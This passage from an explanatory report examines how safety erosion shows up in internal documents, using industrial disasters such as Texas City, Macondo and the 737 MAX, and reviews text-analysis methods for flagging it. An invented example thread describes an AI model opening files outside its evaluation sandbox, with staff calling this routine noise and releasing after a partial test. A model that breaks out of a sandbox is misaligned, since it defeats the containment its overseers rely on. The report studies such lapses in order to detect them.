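The messages about money were mostly written in a different register. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting the business units' cash costs by at least 25 percent. One refinery leader thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make all of it, but Texas City made nearly all of it. In October 2002, two months after the study in the table, the vice president for refining said refining was in "crisis mode" financially. The manager of the part of Texas City that later exploded responded by telling supervisors that safety should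 not be compromised and that there would be no new training courses.

An email from January 2002 comes closest to the physical cause of the disaster. Engineers designing a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, for another unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve the unit that later exploded. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and a refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The unit kept its open stack, although a company standard said that such stacks should be phased out. The email appears to be about pipe sizes and money, and a reader would have to know the standard and the purpose of the larger pipe to see that it concerned safety.

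EHS Today's *CSB* reports that BP disputed the importance of the budget, saying its own investigation had not found funding decisions to be a root cause. The Chemical Safety Board disagreed, and BP's internal documents support the Board's view. In an October 2002 analysis, the company wrote that the refinery's poor condition was "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending" over the previous decade.

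Although people wrote plainly about danger in general, the records contained very little about how the tower was being run. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators did not report it, and managers did not check the computer records. Of eight earlier incidents involving the same blowdown system, three were in no BP database and five were filed as environmental releases. The high liquid levels are the closest thing at Texas City to what Vaughan found at NASA, a deviation that had become normal. They were in the instrument data, but people seem to have had no reason to write about them.

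### The price of an enclosure

On 23 January 2010 a hose burst at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, and sprayed phosgene on Carl "Danny" Fish, an employee, who died the next evening. Phosgene is used to make insecticides, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The burst hose caused the plant's third toxic leak in 33 hours.

The Chemical Safety Board released company papers from 1988 about handling phosgene more safely. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, describes two memos. In one, dated 29 April, the writer criticized General Electric for spending $40 million on an enclosed phosgene plant, or about $4 billion per life saved, and called it a precedent that served neither the industry nor the public. In the other, dated 19 May, DuPont engineers compared four ways of supplying phosgene at Belle. They estimated that making it inside a sealed building,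 with equipment to clean any escaping gas, would save 14.4 lives over 10,000 years compared with the same plant in the open, or about one life every 700 years. The enclosure would cost $2 million. They granted that the business might be able to afford it, but asked whether DuPont could afford the precedent for other highly toxic materials.

DuPont went on buying phosgene in cylinders. The Board concluded that an enclosure could have prevented Fish's death, as Insurance Journal (2011) reports.

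The memo that sets "a value of life plus public outrage at $143 [million]" is a poor example of eroding safety, though it is unpleasant to read, because the engineers had not drifted into accepting the hazard. They recognized it, estimated it and argued openly against spending the money, 22 years before the accident. Because they wrote down their estimate and their reasoning, others can challenge either one. Flagging documents like this one would have the same drawback as counting "acceptable risk" at NASA, and the obvious way to avoid a flag would be to stop writing the analysis.

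Later records at Belle look more like erosion, and they contain hardly any striking language. The plant was supposed to replace its phosgene hoses at least once a month, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *News Conference Statements* (2011) say that the one that burst had been in use for seven months. Another hose had failed similarly a few hours earlier, and nobody investigated. An employee had recommended a hose made of Monel, a nickel alloy, as safer and cheaper in the long run, but the plant never used it, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation Finds Three DuPont Accidents in Belle, West Virginia*. Until the January when the hose burst, Belle had the best safety record of any DuPont production site. Comparing the replacement schedule with the maintenance log would have revealed the overdue hose without anyone having to read emails.

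In response to the Board's findings, DuPont said that safety was a core value and that it had carried out every recommendation from its own investigation.

### Emails from the last week at Macondo

Oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well on 20 April 2010 and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven people died. The crew had just cemented a steel pipe into the bottom of the well, and the cement was supposed to keep the oil and gas in. A congressional committee published some of the engineers' emails that June. *Deep Water* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) then examined the decisions behind them.

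Some of the emails sound frantic. Six days before the blowout, Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, called Macondo a "nightmare well which has everyone all over the place". On 17 April, John Guide, who led the BP team responsible for the well, told his manager that last-minute changes had brought the supervisors on the rig to their wits' end, and that they were "flying by the seat of our pants". He said the operation would not succeed if this continued, and his manager replied that they would talk.

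Software that searches for distress would have found these messages easily, but neither was a warning about a blowout. Morel was apologizing to a colleague for a late request. Guide was asking what authority he had after a reorganization, and he blamed some of the chaos on "paranoia" among the engineering managers. If his email points to a safety problem, the problem is confusion about who was in charge.

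The best-known message concerned centralizers, which hold a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. Halliburton, the cementing contractor, had run a computer model, and the results indicated that the job needed more than the six centralizers on the rig. BP flew out 15 more. Guide objected that they were the wrong design and would take ten hours to install, and the team went ahead with six. On 16 April another BP engineer, Brett Cocales, wrote to Morel: "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". He added that Guide was right about the "risk/reward equation".

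Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that the engineers were thinking of commercial risk. They expected to spend time and money on repairs if the cement job was poor. The email supports him, since Cocales said he would rather do such a repair than get the pipe stuck. On this reading, Cocales was careless about cost and had not considered an explosion at all. That is arguably worse than indifference to people's lives, which is how the email reads after 11 deaths, but it is a different failing. A reader who took "risk" to mean danger would misunderstand the email much as the Challenger inquiry misunderstood "acceptable risk". The National Commission was unsure whether more centralizers would have prevented the blowout, but it criticized how BP reached the decision.

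The plainest technical warning was in a report that Halliburton's engineer emailed to BP as an attachment on 18 April. The report's model, run with seven centralizers, predicted a "SEVERE gas flow problem". Guide later testified that he had not seen this before the accident. Software could find an alarming phrase deep in an unread attachment better than a busy engineer could, but it would still need to distinguish this report from all the other modeling reports that contain worrying results.

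There is almost no written record of the crew's last chance to notice the leak. On the evening of 20 April, they lowered the pressure in the well to test whether the cement was holding. Pressure kept building in the drill pipe, which meant the cement was not holding. The men on the rig discussed the pressure, accepted an explanation they called the "bladder effect", and declared the test a success. The National Commission found that BP had no written procedure for running the test or interpreting the result.

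Transocean, the rig's owner, did have a record of a similar near miss. In December 2009, one of its North Sea crews nearly lost control of a well because they stopped watching for leaks after a successful pressure test. Transocean prepared a presentation about it and later sent an advisory to part of its North Sea fleet, but neither reached the Deepwater Horizon. Babcock & Wilcox had failed in the same way after the near miss at Toledo. People at both companies understood what had happened and wrote down the lesson, but the operators who needed it never got it.

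The National Commission blamed the blowout mainly on management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and noted that many of their riskier decisions had saved time. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said before the report came out that he had found no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety.

### Which of these could text analysis have caught?

Plainly stated danger is the easiest to find, and the Texas City documents would have produced many flags. But the people who needed to act had already read the documents and had written several of them. Chun Wei Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, describes warnings before a disaster as "filtered out or not recognized as such". That fits Karrasch, who thought a question about uncovering a reactor core was routine. It fits the refinery's leaders less well, because they recognized the danger but chose remedies for a different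 problem. Turner would probably have called Texas City an accident rather than a disaster in his sense. Flagging the danger to the head of the refinery would have achieved very little, because his own slides already described it. A flag might have helped if it had gone to someone who had power over the budget and had not already settled on the injury rate as the measure of safety.

Software could help in such cases by checking whether anything happened next. At Babcock & Wilcox, it could have matched Kelly's question with Dunn's and Hallman's and shown that plants still had no new instruction. Texas City already had figures of this kind. It completed 95 percent of its process safety actions on time in 2002 but only 79 percent in 2004, after managers had removed the measure from the bonus formula. Vocabulary helps here only to identify a question as being about safety. After that, the useful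 information is who received the question, when, and whether the answer dealt with the hazard. A record that an item was closed doesn't show that the hazard was dealt with. In 1994, an engineer at Texas City closed an action on relief valves after misreading a contractor's study, which had left out the line from the tower that later overflowed.

Softened warnings are harder to detect, but software has a reasonable chance of finding them when both versions survive. It could compare Dunn's "very serious matter" with Hallman's request six months later, or the Telos report with the cheerful email that accompanied its findings. Summaries are nearly always milder than the documents they summarize, so the software has to check whether a particular fact has disappeared or moved to a less prominent place. No stronger version of Kelly's warning existed, so a reader had to notice that he was firm in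 his instructions to operators but tentative with his colleagues.

Text analysis could not have caught the dangers that nobody wrote down. Computer records showed the overfilled tower, maintenance dates showed the old hose, and readings on the rig showed the failed pressure test. A system might have detected the missing reports, but only by starting from such data and comparing it with the reports people filed.

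Texas City is also one of the few cases with records of the same language at sites that did not have an explosion. In March 2004 BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company and found "widespread tolerance of non-compliance with basic HSE rules" (HSE stands for health, safety and environment). The most common problem, weak leadership and accountability, appeared in 28 of the business units. A detector trained on those phrases would have flagged most of BP. Financial losses did distinguish Texas City from the rest. Five months after the review, the refinery's process safety manager presented a figure showing that it accounted for more than 90 percent of the money that BP's refining business had lost to process safety incidents so far that year.

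## Turning accident records into a list of signs to look for

The shuttle, refinery and drilling documents share little vocabulary, but they show some of the same habits, such as asking an objector for proof or leaving a question about a hazard unanswered. The table lists eight of these habits as signs to look for in another organization's files. Each of them also occurs where nothing is wrong.

| What a reader needs | Sign | What counts | Source case | Innocent reading |
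| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words alone | Past success | A record without accidents stands in for a test or analysis | NASA accepted new seal damage as "within experience base" | Conditions have not changed, so experience is real evidence |
| Words alone | Schedule | Someone gives time or cost as the reason to skip a check or safeguard | A BP manager objected that more centralizers at Macondo would take ten hours | The check would have added little |
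| Words alone | Soft wording | A mild or vague term replaces a plain one for a hazard | A Babcock & Wilcox memo called a rule to protect the reactor core a change in "philosophy" | Insiders know the mild term's exact meaning |
| An exchange | Shifted burden | An objector has to prove danger before others will stop | Columbia's engineers had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures | Tests have already settled the question |
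| An exchange | Unanswered concern | A question about a hazard gets no reply that deals with the hazard | The questions in Hallman's 1978 memo about emergency cooling got no written answer before the Three Mile Island accident | Someone answered by phone |
| Change over time | Renamed anomaly | People move an unexpected event to a routine category without a new finding | Foam loss became "in family" | The finding exists in another document |
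| Change over time | Renewed waiver | People extend a temporary exception without new evidence | A NASA manager waived the launch constraint on the seals six times in a row, then again for Challenger | The repair is slow, and someone reassesses the risk each time |
| Change over time | Silence | People stop writing about a hazard that nobody has fixed | Alarm at Marshall about the booster joint died down, although NASA kept the joint | Another team has taken over the work |

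Soft wording belongs in the last group whenever an earlier, blunter version survives, because the reader can then compare the two.

### Why exchanges and changes carry more information

A sign is useful if it turns up more often in teams whose safety practice is eroding than in teams whose practice is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phrase appears in the files of 90 percent of eroding teams and 75 percent of sound ones. Finding it multiplies the odds of erosion by only 1.2. If a waiver renewed for the third time without new evidence appears in the files of 30 percent of eroding teams and 3 percent of sound ones, finding it multiplies the odds by ten, even though most eroding teams never show it. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. Nobody seems to have measured it for any of the eight signs, so the ranking here is based on argument.

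Signs that depend on words alone probably have low ratios because organizations teach their staff what to write, as NASA did with "acceptable risk". A reader can check signs that depend on an exchange. For example, if a question about a hazard has no reply in the thread, the reader can ask the person who raised it whether anyone answered.

Looking at changes over time lets the reader compare an organization with its own past, so its house jargon mostly doesn't affect the comparison. NASA kept using the word "acceptable" while the burns it covered got deeper. The timing of a change can also help separate erosion from honest learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest testing successive versions of an AI developer's safety policy by checking whether changes follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or competitive events, which would indicate normalization. A reader could similarly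 check whether someone renewed a waiver after a test result or after a rival released a product.

These signs take more work to find. The reader needs a nearly complete record, because a question answered in a missing channel looks unanswered, and a team that moves to a new chat tool appears to have stopped talking. Searching for particular words is still a quick way to find the passages worth reading.

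### Coding an invented thread

The company and the messages in this example are invented. The company's rules require an evaluation of each model's hacking ability before customers get the model. The evaluation consists of 200 test tasks run in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The release is due on day 9. The table summarizes ten messages and shows the signs that two careful readers might mark.

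| Day | Message | Reader A | Reader B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The evaluation lead reports that the servers keep crashing, so the full run will end on day 12 | None | None |
| 1 | The release manager asks if a partial run would do, since day 9 can't move | Schedule | None |
| 2 | An engineer reports that the model opened files outside the sandbox in three tasks, and calls it "a containment problem" | None | None |
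| 3 | The evaluation lead writes that the last two models passed easily, so a partial run should be enough | Past success | Past success |
| 3 | A safety reviewer asks whether anyone knows why the model opened those files | Unanswered concern | None |
| 4 | The release manager asks what harm the reviewer expects, and offers to hold the release if there is one | Shifted burden | None |
| 5 | The engineer reports two more cases and calls them "the usual sandbox noise" | Renamed anomaly | Renamed anomaly |
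| 6 | The release manager approves release after a partial run because of the date, with the full run due by day 20 | Schedule | Schedule |
| 8 | The evaluation lead tells executives that the evaluation is "substantially complete" with "no blocking issues" | None | Soft wording |
| 20 | The release manager moves the full run to day 34 because the next model needs the servers | Renewed waiver, silence | Renewed waiver |

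The readers agree on four of the nine marks. On day 1, Reader B sees only a question from the release manager and waits to make a mark until somebody skips a check. On day 3, Reader B accepts that the reviewer never got a proper answer, but has already marked the "sandbox noise" message for the same lapse and doesn't want to count it twice.

The message on day 4 is harder to judge. Reader B thinks a manager has to ask something, and this one offered to hold the release. Reader A notices that release is now the default, and that the reviewer must name a harm to stop it when nobody yet knows why the model opened the files. Columbia's engineers were in a similar position when they requested pictures of the wing.

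On day 8 the readers swap roles. Reader A knows that "blocking" is a defined category at this company and accepts the summary. Reader B objects that the executives can't tell from it that a large part of the test is missing, or that the model left its sandbox. They also disagree about what it means that nobody mentions the files after day 5. Reader B thinks the discussion may have moved to a bug tracker.

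The readers disagreed about both exchange signs, even though exchanges are supposed to be better evidence than phrases. Written rules would help with some of this. If the rules counted a reply as an answer only when it says what someone checked, and allowed two marks for one lapse, Reader B would have to mark the reviewer's question too. But no rule can establish whether the manager's offer was sincere. To judge that, the readers would have to see what the manager did once somebody named a harm.

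The signs don't show that the release was dangerous. The full run might find nothing, and the engineer might be right about the noise. Real correspondence would contain far fewer signs than this thread, which was written only to display them.

### What a list made from failures cannot show

The list has the same weakness as the accident reports it draws on. Every source case ended in an accident, so nobody knows how often these signs appear without one. BP's company-wide audit review is one of the few comparisons available, and its results were discouraging.

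The research literature has the same gap. *Causal and corrective organisational culture* (Hald, Gillespie and Reader, 2021) reviewed 74 case-study articles about failures of ethics and of risk management, and found 23 common cultural factors and a usual order of events. First, an organization's culture produces a bad practice, for example through poor priorities or inadequate training. Then people who could correct the practice don't. Most of the eight signs concern this failure to correct, with the schedule sign as the main exception.

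Hald and colleagues also found that managers' failure to listen to warnings more often preceded loss of life than other kinds of harm. This gives some support for treating an unanswered concern as a sign, but it only compares one kind of failure with another. Staff may give more warnings when lives are at risk, or investigators may search harder for ignored warnings after people die.

In *Problems in dealing with problems*, Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025) combined language processing with close reading of 54 British public inquiries. They divided correcting a problem into identifying it, interpreting it and acting on it, and found breakdowns in all three. The list of signs covers interpretation and action reasonably well, through renamed anomalies and unanswered concerns. It is weak on identification, because people don't write about a problem they haven't noticed. Like the other accident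 records, these inquiries investigated failures.

Internal documents are also one-sided, because only insiders write them. *It depends who you ask* (Hald, Gillespie and Reader, 2023) compared 40 witness statements from hospital staff with 53 from patients and relatives after a healthcare failure. The two groups gave different accounts of the causes. If staff all overlook a problem, their messages probably won't mention it.

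A better design starts with many organizations, whether or not they failed. Reader and Gillespie did this in *Target pressure and corporate scandals*, using 71,830 anonymous online reviews by employees of 218 companies. But employees write these reviews for strangers, and may describe pressure to meet targets quite differently in a message to their own manager.

### Reading without the outcome

Knowing the outcome distorts how researchers code cases as well as which ones they choose. In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, Strauch (2015), of the US National Transportation Safety Board, answers no to both questions. Researchers don't agree on what safety culture is. Questionnaires mostly measure attitudes, which an accident can change, and observing a workforce closely enough to assess its safety culture can take years.

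Asking people before an accident may not work either. Strauch cites Antonsen's study of an offshore platform where workers happened to have filled in a safety questionnaire before an accident. Their answers suggested that people followed procedures and reported incidents much more reliably than they did. The workers may have believed what they wrote, and if so, their emails would probably have sounded just as reassuring.

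Strauch would have investigators judge particular decisions instead of culture. They would ask whether managers acted against information they had or against something self-evident, or failed to act when they should have. His main example is a Washington subway crash in June 2009, when a train under automatic control hit a stopped train and killed nine people. The track circuit that should have detected the stopped train had failed a test six months earlier. Staff replaced parts of it two months before the crash and worked on it again six days before, but it remained unreliable both times. Managers never ordered trains to slow down there. Officials had also classed track circuit alarms as needing no specific response. A reader with only the maintenance records and the alarm rules could have marked this as a renamed anomaly before the crash.

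Anyone coding old documents can apply this discipline by opening the files in date order and recording, for each mark, what the writers could have known that day. Strauch also asks whether the accident would have happened without the error, which keeps investigators from blaming every flaw they find. Nobody can ask this before there is an accident, so a reader using the list in advance will collect many lapses that would never have hurt anyone.

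### The 737 MAX messages

None of the eight signs came from the Boeing 737 MAX, so we can use its records to check the signs against another industry. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data. In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 pages of internal messages, many of them about pilot training.

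Boeing wanted regulators to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX after "Level B" training, a computer course with no simulator time. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had agreed in 2011 to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots couldn't fly the two models interchangeably.

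The best-known message says the plane "is designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Johnsson and Beene (2020), in *‘Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys’*, date it to 2016, while Gates and Kamb, in *Boeing worker on Max*, date it to 2017. It matches none of the eight signs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) acknowledged that some of the more memorable quotes might be bravado. Boeing said a small number of employees wrote the messages, mainly technical pilots and simulator staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, found no safety risks in them beyond those it was already reviewing.

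Several less colorful messages do match the list. In a June 2013 email summarizing a meeting, the writer warned that if Boeing emphasized MCAS as "a new function there may be greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to present it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. The email is unusually good evidence of soft wording because the writer gave the reason for it.

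In July 2014 Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot, wanted to describe a technique in a pilot checklist as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill". A colleague feared that younger pilots no longer found it intuitive. Forkner replied the same day, "Probably true, but it's the box we're painted into". Software that looked for missing replies would have overlooked this exchange, since Forkner replied and even agreed with the concern. It counts as an unanswered concern only because the definition requires a reply to deal with the hazard.

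In June 2017 an airline was considering simulator sessions for its MAX pilots. Forkner wrote that Boeing didn't understand "what is to be gained" from them, so the airline had to justify training it wanted for its own pilots. He also listed the regulators that had already accepted the computer course, as Gates and Kamb report, and the airline gave in within days.

The case for an innocent reading of these messages is fairly strong. According to a 2015 FAA memo quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it was "common practice" for manufacturers to request minimal training because of the cost to their customers. The former head of the MAX program told the committee that the aim was safety, because a pilot might fly the MAX and its predecessor on the same day and shouldn't have to keep track of which one it was. Messages pressing for less training may therefore be common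 in the files of planes that never crashed.

The best match is visible only across several documents spanning three years. In May 2013 the MAX's chief project engineer emailed senior staff a list of risks that linked MCAS to the training goal. In 2015 the FAA group that would decide on training named six systems that might require more of it, and MCAS was not among them. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 and gave it much more control over the plane. The FAA group approved Level B training that August and learned of the redesign only after the first crash. Boeing had recorded a concern and then made a change that should have raised it again, but the people deciding on training heard nothing about it. A reader with both the internal email and the FAA correspondence could have noticed this in the summer of 2016.

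The MAX is also an imperfect example of safety erosion. The list of signs came mostly from people who believed what they were writing, but whoever explained why MCAS shouldn't sound new knew the purpose of the wording. In *Chair DeFazio's Statement on Newly-Released Boeing Emails* (2020), the committee's chair saw "a coordinated effort" to conceal critical information from regulators and the public. The signs can evidently appear in deliberate conduct as well as drift, and the two would need different responses when flagged.

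The list also misses companies that promise a safety finding before anyone has made it. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the question. A ninth sign could cover this, but it would be one more sign taken from a known failure, and it would need testing on records that weren't used to write it.

The MAX is also an easier test of the existing eight signs than it looks. Committee staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and quoted the passages that bore on two crashes they already knew about. In the messages, employees complained that Boeing had hired the same simulator supplier for another plane, the 777X, on an even more aggressive schedule. The 777X program's files would be a better test of the list than more messages about the MAX.

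## Methods of text analysis and how well they have worked on organizations

The staff of a large company write more than any team of readers could get through, so software would have to do at least the first pass. It can count words from a list, apply a classifier trained on labelled examples, measure how people's use of a term changes over time, or give each passage to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with written instructions.

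To compare these methods, suppose that on day 5 of the invented thread the engineer wrote:

> Two more tasks opened files outside the sandbox. The same thing happened on Tuesday, so I'm logging it as the usual sandbox noise. Dana asked why it happens, but nothing broke, and we can look into it after the release.

Dana is the safety reviewer who asked about the files on day 3. A human reader with the list of signs would probably mark a renamed anomaly and an unanswered concern. The reader might also mark "nothing broke" as past success and "after the release" as schedule.

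### Counting words from a dictionary

In text analysis, a dictionary is a list of words that stand for an idea. The software calculates what percentage of the words in a passage are on the list. Suppose one list stands for routine ("usual", "same", "normal", "expected") and another for alarm ("danger", "unsafe", "breach", "broke"). The engineer's message has 37 words. Two of them (5.4 percent) are on the routine list, and one (2.7 percent) is on the alarm list.

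Counting the alarm word is a mistake, since the engineer wrote that nothing broke. The match on routine words is correct only by luck, because "the usual lunch order, same as Tuesday" would have scored much higher. Dana's question isn't counted because "asked" and "why" are too common to put on a list.

Scoring text with a word list requires no labeled messages, and anyone can check why a passage got its score. But whoever writes the list has to know which words matter, and an outsider making one for NASA would not have thought to include "a long day".

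One remedy is to take the list from the documents themselves. Railway workers in Great Britain send in about 200,000 reports a year of close calls, which are hazards that have not yet caused an accident. *From free-text to structured safety management* describes how software cleaned up 219,231 of these reports and selected the ones that workers had filed under slips, trips and falls. The software then listed every run of one to five words in order of frequency. A person picked out the phrases relevant to safety, such as "trip hazard" and "pit cover", and the software used them to sort reports by cause. The paper reports mixed accuracy, with the best results for the causes that workers reported most often. This is a problem for early warning, because a new hazard starts with very few reports.

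### Training a classifier on labelled text

To train a classifier, people first label a large number of messages, say 2,000, by whether each one contains a renamed anomaly. The software gives every word or short phrase a weight and adjusts the weights until they separate the two groups as well as possible. To judge a new message, it adds up the weights of the words and phrases in it and converts the total into a probability that the message contains a renamed anomaly.

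Suppose every message starts at −3.0, because renamed anomalies are rare, and "usual" adds 1.5, "noise" adds 1.2 and "same as" adds 0.8. If the other words in the engineer's message have weights near zero, the total is 0.5. The standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^−0.5), gives a 62 percent probability that the message renames an anomaly. Newer classifiers use word order, so they can learn to tell "nothing broke" from "it broke", but they need labels just as much.

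A classifier can find combinations that nobody would have thought to put on a list. But a classifier trained on the sandbox team's messages would keep flagging speech recognition engineers, who routinely write about noise. A classifier will also copy its labellers' judgments. Readers A and B disagreed about five of the nine marks in the invented thread, and a classifier trained on Reader B's marks would learn to pass over the reviewer's question.

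The rarer a sign is, the more messages people have to label to find examples of it. If one message in 500 contained a renewed waiver, they would have to read about 100,000 messages to find 200 examples. A developer could avoid this work by using outcomes as labels if it had enough of them. Thousands of companies have paid fines for breaking rules, but AI developers have had far too few major accidents to train a model on.

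### Tracking a term with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents which words usually appear near a given word. Software learns these lists from billions of webpages, and words that appear near similar words, such as "targets" and "goals", get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows line up. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means the lists have no similarity.

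To track a change, the software can average the embeddings of the words around every mention of files outside the sandbox, month by month. It then compares each average with two reference points, one built from "breach", "escape" and "containment" and the other from "usual", "known" and "flaky". In a hypothetical example, similarity to the breach words might fall from 0.60 in January to 0.35 in June, while similarity to the routine words rises from 0.30 to 0.55. The team would have gone from describing the files as a breach to describing them as a glitch. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to directly measuring whether a team has renamed an anomaly.

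The engineer's message can't show any of this by itself, because it is only one of June's mentions of the files. If the team mentions the files only three times a month, the averages will vary widely by chance. The method also doesn't show why the wording changed. For example, the team might have learned in March that the files were harmless. The method doesn't require labeled messages, but someone has to choose the reference words and read enough passages to check that the scores measure what they should.

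Reader and Gillespie (2024), in *Investigating the role of organizational culture in corporate scandals*, used embeddings to compare companies. They chose 17 seed words for pressure to meet targets, including "bonus", "ruthless" and "workload", and took the midpoint of their embeddings. They then scored each company's employee reviews by how close the words were, on average, to that point, deliberately ignoring negation and tone. In the sentence that ranked 100th for target pressure, an employee asked for pay to keep up with inflation and for more rewards for "key people", which is a complaint about pay rather than about targets. The ranking still made rough sense, since the theme had disappeared by the 100,000th sentence.

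### Giving a language model a written rubric

A rubric contains the instructions a human coder would get: a definition of each sign, what counts and what doesn't, and a few examples. The language model receives the rubric with the passage and returns a decision on each sign, preferably with the words that support the decision and the most plausible innocent reading.

One line of the rubric might be "Mark an unanswered concern if someone asks about a hazard and no reply states what anyone checked." With this line, a capable model should mark the engineer's message, because "nothing broke" doesn't explain why the files were opened. It should also mark "the usual sandbox noise" as a renamed anomaly. But the message doesn't show whether Dana got a proper answer in a meeting, or whether the team calls this behavior "sandbox noise" because of tests it ran last year. Checking would require the rest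 of the thread and the earlier test report.

The model doesn't have to be trained on thousands of labeled messages, but people still have to code a few hundred passages by hand, because otherwise there is no way to tell a correct reading from a merely fluent one. Changing a sentence of the rubric or switching to a newer version of the model can change the marks, so a jump in flags the week after an upgrade might have nothing to do with the company.

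Psychologists have written something close to a rubric for unanswered concerns. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025), or EARS, sorts how people on a flight deck respond when someone raises a safety concern. They may act on the concern, decline to act, question it, elaborate on it, dismiss it, or give it only token attention. EARS counts reasonable disagreement as listening, so the engineer could have declined to investigate before the release and still have listened, by giving a reason that addressed Dana's question. The actual reply looks more like a dismissal.

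### Employee reviews and later misconduct

No study appears to have predicted a major accident from an organization's internal messages. The closest work on whole companies predicts misconduct from anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor, a website for rating employers.

The best evidence that text analysis can predict misconduct comes from *Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021). Campbell and Shang expected employees to know about misconduct and weak controls, and to reveal this in their reviews. According to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, they took more than 11,500 words from reviews of over 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016, and used an algorithm to match the words with later violations. The resulting score separated high-risk firms from low-risk ones and improved predictions for cases not used to build it. It gave at least a year's notice,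 and it tracked misconduct at the bank Wells Fargo between 2009 and 2013, before the scandal over its two million fake accounts broke in 2016.

Some of the predictive words are puzzling. Good Jobs First, whose Violation Tracker database the study used, quotes a list of "misconduct words" that includes "hostile" and "harass" but also "compliance", "meritocracy" and "strict". Employees may write about compliance because their company has been in trouble before or is in a heavily regulated industry. A detector that used this list would flag an AI developer for discussing its safety rules.

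Reader and Gillespie also used text written before the outcome. They scored reviews from 2016 and 2017, then looked for scandals between January 2018 and June 2020. The person searching the news did not know the companies' scores. Of the 218 companies, 48 had a scandal. A company whose score was one standard deviation above average had about 2.9 times an average company's odds of a scandal (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3). The score was also associated with scandals recorded on Wikipedia, but not with a measure based on Google searches, which had picked up old scandals and a product line named "scandal".

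This is weaker evidence of prediction than Campbell and Shang's, since Reader and Gillespie tested their model only on the companies they had fitted it to. Some of the misconduct was probably also going on while employees wrote the reviews. Banks and other financial firms made up 32 of the 218 companies but 16 of the 48 with scandals, and "bonus", "targets" and "rewards" are everyday words in finance. The analysis controlled for industry using only three broad groups and put financial firms in the same group as makers of consumer goods, so a high score may partly reflect that a company is a financial firm.

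Reader and Gillespie also read the 1,000 sentences that scored highest for target pressure. These included employees' accounts of pressure to lie to clients, and of people who were fired or pilloried for raising objections. In the published version, they describe three features of high-pressure companies: targets beyond employees' control, serious consequences for missing them, and a belief that the ends justify the means. The software was useful here because it picked out few enough sentences for two people to read from tens of thousands of reviews, and this use of the method doesn't depend on forecasting.

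Cavicchini, Ferraro and Samila, in *Under Pressure*, found a similar pattern at 925 US firms. Companies whose reviews showed more performance pressure paid more in fines for misconduct, particularly if they were decentralized. Causation could run either way, since a company that has just paid a large fine may press its staff harder to make up the money.

### Measuring an organization's culture

Some researchers have tried to measure culture itself from text, though culture doesn't leave a record of fines and news stories as misconduct does. *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* reviewed 35 articles with 135 different indicators that don't require asking employees anything. Many of these indicators come from the language of annual reports, reviews and emails.

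These indicators do not combine well. When researchers applied 83 of them to 312 large European companies, the indicators distinguished between companies and between industries. But indicators from the same source tended to move together, whichever aspect of culture they were meant to measure. An integrity score from employee reviews correlated more strongly with other scores from reviews than with an integrity score from earnings calls. Employees and managers may experience the same company differently. For an AI developer, scores from chat messages, incident reports and board slides may therefore not be comparable, and averaging them could hide important disagreements between sources.

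Walczak and Sullivan's *In Their Words* (2017) is about organizations where a technical failure can kill people or damage the environment. It argues that employees' vocabulary reflects what their organization values. The method, STAR', uses rules of thumb to classify an organization's culture from interviews in which employees talk about their jobs. Walczak and Sullivan use "predict" to mean assigning an organization to a type of culture, so even perfect accuracy would only separate organizations that already differ and wouldn't show that those with the less reliable culture went on to have failures. People may also describe their work more carefully to an interviewer than to a colleague.

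### What pilots say to each other

Recordings of flight crews talking to each other as they work are closer to internal messages than any review is. *Analyzing Cockpit Communications* (Sexton and Helmreich, 2000) used a computer to count words spoken by crews in a Boeing 727 simulator and compared the counts with crew members' performance and errors. Some correlations were moderate to high. Language in a crew's first flights was also associated with its performance and errors on later ones, which matters more for early warning.

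Sexton and Helmreich called their results preliminary. They also found that "we", "our" and "us" became more common the longer a crew flew together, and that captains used these words more than first officers or flight engineers. A count of "we" therefore partly measures rank and time together, so a fair comparison would need people in the same role at the same stage. The engineer in the invented message also wrote "we" to put off looking into the files.

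*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses transcripts of 172 flights between 1962 and 2018 to study real accidents. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation between crew members, marked each turn in which someone raised a hazard, and recorded how others responded within the next three turns.

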